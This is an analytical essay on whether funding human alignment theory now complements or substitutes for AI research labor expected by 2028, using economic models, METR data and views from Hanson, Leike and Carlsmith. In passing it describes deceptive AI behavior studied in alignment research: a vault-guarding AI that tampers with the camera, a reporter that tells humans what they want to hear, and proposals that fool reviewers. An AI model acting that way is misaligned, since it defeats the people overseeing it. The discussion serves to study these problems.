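# Human alignment theory today and future AI research labor: substitutes or complements?

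## Alignment theory, AI researchers and the question of what to fund now

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is needed because developers don't write out a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They train a model on examples and feedback, and the model picks up some pattern of behavior that fits them. That pattern may not hold in situations outside the training. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast. Around 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it to write poetry too, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

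Anyone who read the poems could see what had gone wrong with Sparrow, and the team could change the training. Alignment researchers worry most about a system so capable that people can no longer tell its good work from work that only looks good. No such system existed to study when the field began, which is one reason the field has two quite different ways of working.

In experimental alignment work, researchers train and test existing models, look inside them, change something and measure the result. Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on what alignment requires and which methods could achieve it. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization, describes theory as writing down a mathematical model of a future AI system and then asking whether a proposed training method would work on it. He works on theory because today's models differ from the ones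 he fears. If two current models debate a question, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. Experiments on current models therefore provide little evidence about a long debate between superhuman ones, but a theorist can still model that debate mathematically.

Experiments and theory inform each other. Irving recalls experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy for the dishonest debater was to make a long, complicated argument that contained an error neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there must be one. The experiments revealed this problem, now known as obfuscated arguments, and theory then generalized it to any system that is strong but not unlimited. Such a system may be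 able to build a false argument whose flaw it cannot find. Irving says the field has no good solution yet.

Theory and experiment also differ in how people can judge the quality of the work. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares experimental alignment research to normal science, which humanity has a decent record of evaluating. He is also fairly hopeful about work that formal methods can check, such as proofs. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, and he considers this a weak test. He points out that alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work is good. Alignment theory as defined above includes both formal and conceptual work, since it contains proofs and arguments about what is worth proving.

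### Worst-case theory and the vault

Worst-case theory is alignment theory that seeks methods that work even if the AI turns out as unfavorably as the assumptions allow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from a small research group called the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and picks a sequence whose picture people like. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture still looks perfect. The AI must still represent the theft, because it used the theft to predict the picture. The problem is to train a "reporter" that draws on this hidden information to answer honestly about whether the diamond is still there. Training on cases that people can check is not enough, because two kinds of reporter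 pass every such case. One translates what the AI has worked out, while the other gives whatever answer a person watching the camera would give, and so fails when the picture is misleading.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if it might produce the bad reporter, without trying to estimate which reporter it would produce. They describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any possible case, however unlikely, where it fails. Suppose the builder suggests giving people AI assistants to help them understand more of what happens in the vault and label harder cases. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the automatic adjustment that produces the model, may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than any process of explanation that people can follow. The model could then contain knowledge of tricks that the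 assisted humans had missed, so training could still produce the bad reporter.

This is a severe standard, and Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for it. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI will break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. Also, a theorist working on greatly simplified cases can go through many ideas quickly without waiting for experimental results. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or would at least understand what makes it so difficult. In 2021 they had a problem stated precisely enough for strangers to work on, and a series of plausible strategies with the reason each one fails. A grant for theory often pays for results like these, and cheap AI labor puts the value of such results in doubt.

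### AI research labor in late 2026

AI research labor is research done by AI systems, counted as an input like human researcher-hours. Some of it already goes into alignment. Researchers have run experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment research with little human help. The main unknown for anyone who funds alignment theory is how much such labor will be able to do, and when.

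The most cited measure of the trend is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

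In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The 27-hour time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Models also fail at some tasks below their horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the times of people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. A thousand separate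 one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, no matter how many the AI completes.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time also matters more for planning two years ahead. Two years contain between six and seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. If the trend lasted that long, 27 hours would become about 2,700, or some sixteen months of full-time work.

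That is an extrapolation, and it concerns tasks with checkable answers. Models did much worse on the few tasks in the November update that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to judging alignment theory. But models had improved at evaluation design too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

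Ordinary work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a starker comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the time horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

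Some forecasters expect these gaps to close soon. The AI Futures Project defines the "superhuman AI researcher" level as roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably reach this level in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

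Carlsmith distinguishes work that can be checked from work that depends on judgment, and alignment theory includes both. Much of the mathematics can be checked, and AI is strongest at checkable work, where its progress is also best measured. Deciding whether an honest reporter is the right thing to want from the vault's AI takes judgment. Measurements of AI on tasks that need judgment are few and mostly poor, and METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A funder in December 2026 can reasonably expect far more capable AI research labor within two years, but has much less reason to expect it to be good at every part of a theorist's job.

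### The funder's choice

Suppose a foundation has enough money to pay one theorist to work on a problem like the one about the vault from January 2027 to the end of 2028. It could instead keep the money and buy AI research labor at the end of 2028. Both plans aim to produce better methods for aligning the powerful systems that come later.

One answer is that the foundation should wait, because AI systems will soon do the theorist's two years of work faster, better and for very little money.

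The opposite answer is to hire the theorist now. AI researchers will need precise definitions, well-posed problems, partial results and people who can judge their work, and more AI labor makes all of these more valuable.

The dispute is over the marginal value of alignment theory funded today, meaning how much better things go with one more theorist-year and the other inputs held fixed. This is easily confused with whether alignment theory matters or whether AI will surpass human theorists. Someone can think theory matters enormously and still advise waiting, because if AI systems would prove the same theorem in 2028, early enough for developers to use it, a grant today does little more than change the theorem's date. It can also make sense to hire theorists now even if AI is certain to surpass them, because later AI systems may get further with their work than without it.

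In the vault case, the grant would give the AI researchers of late 2028 a sharper definition of honest reporting and a longer list of strategies that fail. Without it, they would start from what people had published by the end of 2026 and have to work out the rest themselves. That might take them an afternoon, or they might confidently pursue the wrong definition. If it took an afternoon, human theory and AI labor would be substitutes, meaning that more of one lowers the marginal value of the other. If they pursued the wrong definition, the two would be complements, meaning that more of one raises the marginal value of the other.

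## What it means for two research inputs to be substitutes or complements

Economists can state the disagreement about the vault exactly. Let H be the amount of human alignment theory that exists when the AI researchers of late 2028 start work, and let A be the amount of AI labor. Together they produce an amount of alignment research, R, whose value, V, could be the chance that developers find a working method before they need it. Human theory and AI labor are complements if the marginal value of H rises as A grows, and substitutes if it falls.

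The marginal product of H is the increase in R from one more unit of H, and its marginal value is the increase in V. The two can differ, because if someone has already solved the whole problem another way, a new lemma still adds to the stock of research but not to the chance of success.

### Quantities and prices

In everyday use, tea and coffee are substitutes because people buy more tea when coffee gets expensive. This sense of the word concerns prices, and Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, distinguishes it from one that concerns quantities. Two inputs are p-substitutes if firms use more of one when the price of the other rises, and p-complements if they use less. They are q-substitutes if using more of one lowers the other's marginal product, and q-complements if using more of one raises it. The definitions above are of the q kind, but with marginal value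 instead of marginal product.

The two senses can give opposite answers about the same pair of inputs. Stern notes that when there are only two inputs, they are normally both p-substitutes and q-complements. Suppose research output is √(H × A), where H is human theory and A is AI labor, and a lab wants 100 units of research. It can use 100 units of theory and 100 of AI labor, or 10 units of theory and 1,000 of AI labor. If AI labor becomes cheap enough, the lab switches to the second mix and uses a tenth as much theory. But one more unit of theory adds about five units of research in the second mix, compared with about half a unit in the first.

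So layoffs or new hiring of theorists would not show that the marginal value of theory had changed. For example, *AI and the research assistant* (2026) examines 56,585 records of economics working papers and finds that, among papers by the same economist, those that disclose AI use credit more research assistants and are longer. AI reduces the hours of assistance that a given study needs, but economists respond by widening their studies, which takes more assistance. The finding is only a correlation, since economists may use AI mostly for their bigger projects. It also concerns how many assistants economists use, not how much one more assistant would have added to any of these papers.

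In the vault case, the q sense is the relevant one for the foundation, because its grant changes the amount of theory in 2028 but has almost no effect on the price or quantity of AI labor.

### Adding, multiplying and a bottleneck

In a 2025 post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described two ways human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People and AI each do some of it, and things go well if the total is large enough. He thinks this model underlies the common view that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AI becomes very powerful, and that research done now is therefore marginal. The model's simplest formula is R = H + A, where R is total research, H is human research and A is AI research.

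In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI systems carry out, so better human understanding makes each unit of AI labor more productive. Gietelink Oldenziel doesn't give an equation, but R = √(HA) expresses the idea. With the square root, doubling both inputs doubles research instead of quadrupling it. Some replies to the post dispute that human supervision will remain the limiting input for long.

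A strict bottleneck is more extreme. Suppose at most five units of AI labor can be productive for each unit of theory. Then R is the smaller of 5H and A. With 10 units of theory, research increases with AI labor up to 50 units and then stays flat.

The elasticity of substitution, s, puts all of these on one scale by measuring how easily one input can replace the other while output stays the same. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a 1% change in the rate at which one can replace the other. John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the concept independently in the early 1930s. In the additive model, s is infinite because one unit of AI labor replaces one unit of theory no matter how little theory is left. In the multiplicative model s is 1, and in the bottleneck model it is 0. If s is constant, a fixed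 amount of human theory limits total research output when s is below 1, however much AI labor there is, but not when s is 1 or more.

Research consists of many tasks, and AI will be able to do some before others. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research on AI along these lines. In the model, people can do every task, AI can do only a share of them, and an elasticity s below 1 determines how far progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another.

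The tasks that only people can do then limit research output. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, output can never exceed (1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − s)) times what people would produce alone. When s is 0 and AI can do half the tasks, people can at best double their output by leaving that half to the AI. When s is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about six times what people would produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

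The way the inputs combine also changes in this model as AI improves. Once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks, people and AI systems work on the same ones, and total research is the sum of what each supplies. The more AI labor there is, the larger that share must be. With 99 times as much AI labor as human labor, for example, the change happens when AI can do 99% of the tasks. The view that the inputs multiply and the view that they add could therefore each be right for different years.

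### When AI labor raises the value of theory

What follows is this report's own working, though each step is standard economics. Write R_H for the marginal product of human theory and R_A for that of AI labor. Write R_HA for the amount by which one more unit of AI labor changes R_H. Suppose research has constant returns, so that doubling both inputs doubles it. Then, as HET Website shows, the elasticity of substitution takes a simple form that goes back to Hicks:

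s = (R_H × R_A) / (R_HA × R)

Rearranging gives R_HA = (R_H × R_A) / (s × R), which is positive for any finite s and zero for the additive model. So with two inputs and constant returns, more AI labor never lowers the marginal product of theory, so it can make theory less valuable only by making further research of any kind less valuable.

The marginal value of theory is V′ × R_H, where V′ is the value of one more unit of research. One more unit of AI labor affects both factors. It raises R_H by R_HA, and it changes V′, because total research is now larger:

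change in the marginal value of theory = V′ × R_HA + V″ × R_A × R_H

Substituting the expression for R_HA gives

change in the marginal value of theory = (V′ × R_H × R_A / R) × (1/s − e), where e = −R × V″ / V′

The number e, the curvature of V, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of research falls when total research rises by 1%. Everything in the first bracket is positive, so the sign depends on the second bracket. **Human theory and AI labor are complements exactly when 1/s is greater than e**, and substitutes when 1/s is less than e.

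The answer therefore depends both on how the inputs combine and on how quickly extra research loses its value. The second factor depends on how far total research falls short of what is needed. Suppose V is the logarithm of R, so that each doubling of research is worth the same. Then e is always 1. In the multiplicative model 1/s is also 1, so the two effects cancel and AI labor has no effect on the marginal value of theory. The multiplicative model alone therefore doesn't settle the case for funding theory now, though people sometimes argue as if it did. Research must also keep its value well enough as it accumulates.

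Assuming constant returns is less restrictive than it may seem, because V can account for diminishing returns. If twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much because they duplicate each other's work, V can include that loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach in its model of AI that speeds up AI research. It treats research effort as an index with constant returns and accounts for diminishing returns in the next step, where effort turns into progress.

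### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of success is P = R² / (R² + 100²), where R is the amount of research. The chance is close to zero when R is far below 100, 50% when R is 100, and close to 100% when R is far above it. Suppose also that a grant would raise human theory from 10 units to 20. The table gives the resulting gain in the chance of success, in percentage points, for different amounts of AI labor.

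| How the inputs combine | A = 0 | A = 50 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 | A = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding: R = H + A | 2.9 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Multiplying: R = √(HA) | 0 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| Bottleneck: R = the smaller of 5H and A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The units are arbitrary, so the rows are not comparable with each other. What matters is how the gain changes along each row.

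When the inputs add, the grant barely raises the chance of success once AI labor is abundant, because at A = 1,000 that chance is already 99% without it. This is the case that people who advise waiting have in mind. But at the left of the row, the gain from the grant rises from 2.9 points with no AI labor to 6.4 points at A = 50, even though adding looks like the purest case of substitution.

This happens because the curve is S-shaped. When research is far short of what is needed, each unit helps more than the one before, because a nearly complete method is worth much more than a fragment of one. AI labor moves the total up to a steeper part of the curve, where ten more units of any research help more. For this curve, e is 4P − 1, which is negative when P is below 25%. In the additive model 1/s is zero, so theory and AI labor are complements when P is below 25% and substitutes when it is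 above.

Someone could reasonably reject the S shape. If the first pieces of alignment research bring the largest gains in safety, the curve flattens from the start and e is never negative. Theory and AI labor that add together are then substitutes at every level. Which curve is right depends on whether half a solution to alignment is worth anything, and people disagree about that.

The turning point is higher when the inputs are multiplied. The grant doubles the product HA, which helps most when the chance of success is around 50%. At A = 1,000, it raises the chance from 50% to 67%. At A = 100,000, the chance is 99% without the grant, so the grant can add little even when the inputs are multiplied. With s = 1, the inputs meet the condition for complements, 1/s > e, as long as P is below 50%.

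The bottleneck row shows no such decline. At A = 50, the existing 10 units of theory are enough to direct all the AI labor, so another 10 would add no useful research. When A is 100 or more, the grant raises useful research from 50 units to 100 and the chance of success from 20% to 50%. AI labor beyond 100 units changes neither figure, because theory is then the scarcer input. A 90% chance of success would require 60 units of theory and at least 300 units of AI labor.

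Theory can still be valuable when AI labor is a substitute for it. In the additive row, increasing AI labor from 50 to 100 units cuts the value of the grant from 6.4 points to 4.3, which is still more than the 2.9 points it would bring with no AI labor. A funder cares about the size of the gain as well as whether AI labor raises or lowers it.

Two funders can also agree about how AI researchers will use human theory and still disagree about the grant. Suppose both accept the multiplicative model, but one expects AI labor to bring the chance of success to 95% even without the grant, while the other expects 20%. More AI labor then makes the grant worth less for the first funder and more for the second.

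### Estimates from AI development

Nobody has measured s for human theory and AI labor. The closest published estimates are for researchers and computing power ("compute") in AI development. Economists want to know s for that pair because it affects whether AI systems could greatly speed up AI progress without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A lab that minimizes its costs will shift from researchers toward compute as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the shift will be larger the more easily one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

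They then repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run instead of its raw compute, because larger models need larger experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a strict bottleneck.

The two results differ because, relative to a researcher's wage, a unit of compute became far cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the same years, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests substitutes if what they were buying got cheaper, and complements if it got more expensive.

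The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and the headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90% of R&D compute and final training runs about 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the result, but a ratio that changed over time could, and the second version's estimate is more vulnerable to this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

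A small experiment gives more direct evidence. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and interpret machine learning experiments. A setup that made Anthropic's Opus 5.0 think much more was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the same model at its highest standard setting, and cost 53% more in total. So more thinking may replace some compute, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

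Other researchers borrow a number from elsewhere in the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI development. Epoch instead gave the example of 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from Epoch's model of AI automation across the whole economy, and he lets it range from 0 to 0.83. These values are based largely on how firms trade off workers against machines.

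The choice of elasticity would affect whether theory and AI labor are complements. With the curve from the example, they would be complements at chances of success below 35% if the elasticity were 2.58, and up to 66% if it were 0.61. If the elasticity were one third or less, they would be complements at any chance of success.

Some other conclusions about AI research barely depend on s. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates how much more productive researchers are overall when AI multiplies their code output by eight. The answer stays within 3% of 2.83 times for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than eight times. But the extra code is also worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel. With substitutes, both effects reverse.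 This near-cancellation depends on the number eight, and the condition for complements has no similar cancellation. Moving s from 0.5 to 2 in the example lowers the turning point from a 75% chance of success to 37.5%.

None of these estimates applies directly to alignment theory, mainly because they describe the wrong pair of inputs. Whitfill and Wu assume, rather than estimate, that a sufficiently advanced AI is a perfect substitute for human researchers, so the elasticity between human and AI labor is infinite in their model. Theorists also need much less compute than people who train models, so a shortage of compute for experiments is little evidence of how theory gets done. And AI developers can measure their progress, for example by the compute needed to reach a given score, but there is no comparable score for a better definition of honest reporting.

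### Where the simple model breaks down

The model treats H and A as quantities combined at a single moment, but theory is a stock and labor is a flow. Any number of AI researchers can use a 2027 counterexample at once in 2028, whereas an hour of AI labor can be used only once. For the vault, H is best read as everything people have worked out by late 2028, and the grant as a small addition to it. The model also has no dates, although a result may be valuable mainly because it comes early.

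Past results can make later research easier if people can build on earlier ideas, or harder if people have already found the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both effects in their model of AI development. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort. Alignment theory is a younger field with fewer settled results, and no one has measured which effect is stronger there.

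Neither input is uniform. A theorist could spend six months on a precise statement of the problem, which might keep AI researchers from pursuing the wrong goal, or on a twentieth variation of a failed strategy, which might not help them at all. A single H does not distinguish between the two, so theory could be a complement to AI labor on average while a particular grant buys only work that AI could easily replace.

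AI labor varies just as much. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hardly anyone believes this, and the same doubt applies to many copies of a weak AI model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. Running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth, because the second run found mostly the same improvements. A thousandfold increase in AI labor could therefore mean a thousand times as many attempts at easy problems or agents that can solve much harder ones, and these would have very different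 effects on the value of human theory.

Research also has more than two inputs, since AI researchers need compute and someone has to read and use what they produce. Stern notes that with three or more inputs, two of them can be q-substitutes in production itself, which the two-input formula rules out. If theorists and AI researchers competed for the attention of the same few engineers at a lab, more output from one group could reduce what the other achieved. With more than two inputs, economists also have to choose among definitions of the elasticity. Stern catalogues ten and shows that they give considerably different results on the same data.

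Better measurement is possible in principle. For AI development, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Someone could ask the leaders of alignment teams the same questions about human theory and AI labor. If they expected doubling both to raise the chance of success by more than the sum of the gains from doubling each alone, they would be describing complements. Their answers would be guesses, and those about 2028 would concern AI systems they have never used. But the survey would cover the right pair of inputs, which no published estimate does.

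## The argument that cheap AI labor makes present theory redundant

A foundation that keeps its money until the end of 2028, instead of paying a theorist now, is relying on five premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do alignment theory.
2. They will be able to do it before developers need the results.
3. They will do it far more cheaply than people can.
4. They will not depend much on what people worked out beforehand.
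5. Money that the foundation saves now will buy this labor later.

The vault problem shows why the argument needs all five conditions. If the AI researchers of late 2028 can prove lemmas but can't tell whether an honest reporter is the right goal, the foundation has saved its money for work that doesn't replace the theorist's. If they can do all of the theorist's job, but not until 2031, and developers need a method in 2029, the work comes too late. If they cost as much as a human theorist, the foundation gets the same research two years later and gains nothing by waiting. If they need a sharp definition to start from and nobody has written one, they may spend the whole budget on the wrong problem. And if the only AI systems good enough belong to a company that uses them for something else, the foundation can't buy the research it saved for.

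The case for waiting is much weaker than any one of its five premises. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure of all five, and someone who is 90% sure of each should be 59% sure. A low figure doesn't make the grant a good one, since the theorist may achieve nothing too. The case is also a composite. People have defended each premise, mostly for other purposes, and few of them conclude that funders should stop paying for theory.

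### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson argued for delaying alignment work without assuming that AI would do any of the research. In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, posted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a list of reasons to work on alignment soon even if no single AI suddenly takes over the world. Hanson replied in the comments that people should be strongly tempted to wait if they will know a lot more later and can turn today's resources into a lot more by then. He thought that solving a problem depends mainly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take. Others doubted this, and one commenter pointed out that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

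Hanson gave a longer version that September, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people in the year 1000 would have known almost nothing useful about preparing for nuclear war or social media addiction, so it would have been silly for them to build a field to study such problems. He argued that people should build a field only just before they use it, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He also expected problems to become visible in time for people to respond. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, from 2022, he gave the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to passengers. The firm would notice quickly and replace the AI.

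The century-long timeline is the part of Hanson's case that has aged worst. Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, and by Hanson's own rule, a field that people will need within a few years is worth building now. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies to a later version of the argument, in which he compared us to people in 1500 trying to control twentieth-century weapons. It accepts that we know far too little about controlling AI but rejects the comparison.

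Hanson's other reason, that saved resources grow, has become stronger. He was thinking of ordinary returns over a long time, but if AI labor gets cheap, the money that buys an hour of a theorist's time today might buy months of AI research in 2028.

### Leike's minimal viable product

The idea of having AI do alignment research owes a lot to Jan Leike. In April 2022, while at OpenAI, he proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. He suggested that people stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves and instead build an AI system only as aligned and capable as it needs to be to speed up alignment research. That research would then help align the next, more capable system. His proposal is one of the earliest entries in *AI-Assisted Alignment*, an index of posts on the approach.

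Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike also thought it easier to recognize a promising alignment idea than to have one, so people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and pick the best. Alignment research at the time had more ideas than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organization turn computing power into progress. The plan did not require fundamentally new ideas from people, which comes close to premise 4, although Leike did not call such ideas worthless.

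The first reply was friendly. Its writer, an alignment researcher, called the prospect a major reason for optimism and also a major reason that the writer's own work might not matter in the long run. But the reply gave four reasons to do alignment research in advance anyway:

- AI systems may be worse at some parts of alignment than at causing trouble.
- People who are good at alignment will be better at telling whether an AI is making progress on it.
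- Some of the work may have to happen in sequence, so an early start helps.
- If alignment turns out to be insoluble, it would be useful to know soon, while people can still decide not to build the dangerous systems.

A less friendly commenter disputed the claim that good ideas are easy to recognize, arguing that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals look promising to a reviewer but only 2^100 of them would work, a proposal chosen only because it looks promising will almost certainly fail. The answer was that the same count applies to proposals written by people, who still sometimes do good work, so counting can't settle the matter. Recognizing a good result is much easier than producing one in mathematics and physics, but it may not be in philosophy.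 The first commenter placed alignment somewhere in between.

Leike conceded part of this. He thought it unlikely that people could always tell good proposals from bad ones, and he hoped AI assistants would help them find flaws. He also noted that reviewers can reject many good ideas, since the AI can supply more, as long as they almost never accept a bad one.

Anyone who prefers human theory also has to answer the original post's argument that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals even with AI help, they can't evaluate human proposals either. Developers will then have no good reason to adopt those proposals, so the difficulty of judging theory lowers the value of the foundation's grant too. Based on the replies, I think it lowers the grant's value less than the value of AI research only to the extent that human theorists aren't trying to please a reviewer.

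Human theorists do want to impress reviewers, but nobody has trained them on millions of examples to do it.

### Stronger versions since 2023

By 2023 Leike was co-leading a team at OpenAI that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), he said that automating 99% or more of the tasks would give 100 to 1,000 times as much research. Those are the limits if the last 1% or 0.1% of the work, which people still do, is a strict bottleneck on everything else. On Leike's figures, then, a little human work would be extremely valuable.

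His most confident statement is *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, after he had moved to Anthropic. He argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. This model could work out how to align a superintelligence if people could. He thinks such a model is in sight. Claude, Anthropic's model, was already writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading, and it had passed the team's interview for research brainstorming.

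Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar claim more carefully. He argues that an AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts would let people do at least as well as they could have done alone, and much faster. He does not promise that anyone will build such an AI safely.

Kim's personal blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* makes the redundancy argument most plainly. Kim reasons that if automated researchers are far more productive than people, they will match a year of today's alignment progress in a day, so today's progress hardly matters. But Kim makes an exception for creating alignment benchmarks, because good ones require deep understanding and philosophical thought that may be hard to automate. Much of alignment theory requires the same kind of thought, so the exception would apply to it too.

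Some people have given up on speculative alignment work for a different reason. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more of it. He thinks current methods will be enough. If he is right, alignment is already likely to succeed, and more research of any kind would add little whether or not AI labor gets cheap.

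### Theory has no score

Companies can improve AI systems most easily on tasks they can score, so it is harder to train an AI to come up with good definitions. Leike says that Anthropic worked on hard "fuzzy" tasks for a good part of 2025 without much progress. His team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

He thinks automated research can get around this, because progress in several areas of alignment can now be scored. In automated auditing, for example, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On measurable tasks like these, AI agents at Anthropic have already beaten the ideas of experienced researchers. These tasks are all experimental, though. For theory, the best reply is that AI systems now prove hard theorems and a computer can check the proofs. That largely answers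 the objection for the mathematical part of theory, but it leaves open who decides which theorems are worth proving.

Leike also answers this objection, saying that decisions that call for research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time, and that models with poor taste could try many things and filter the results. This is more convincing for a team that runs experiments than for a theorist, because a bad experiment usually produces a disappointing number, while a bad definition can lead to a long series of correct proofs about the wrong thing. The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of its importance, since Christiano and colleagues could have chosen the wrong problem in an afternoon.

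Carlsmith offers a better reason for optimism. Ordinary science also requires conceptual thinking. A biologist has to notice when an experiment isn't measuring what it seems to measure, so companies that want AI to do biology have a commercial reason to make it good at this. Some of that skill should carry over to alignment theory, though this will be hardest to confirm on questions where neither an experiment nor a proof can expose a mistake.

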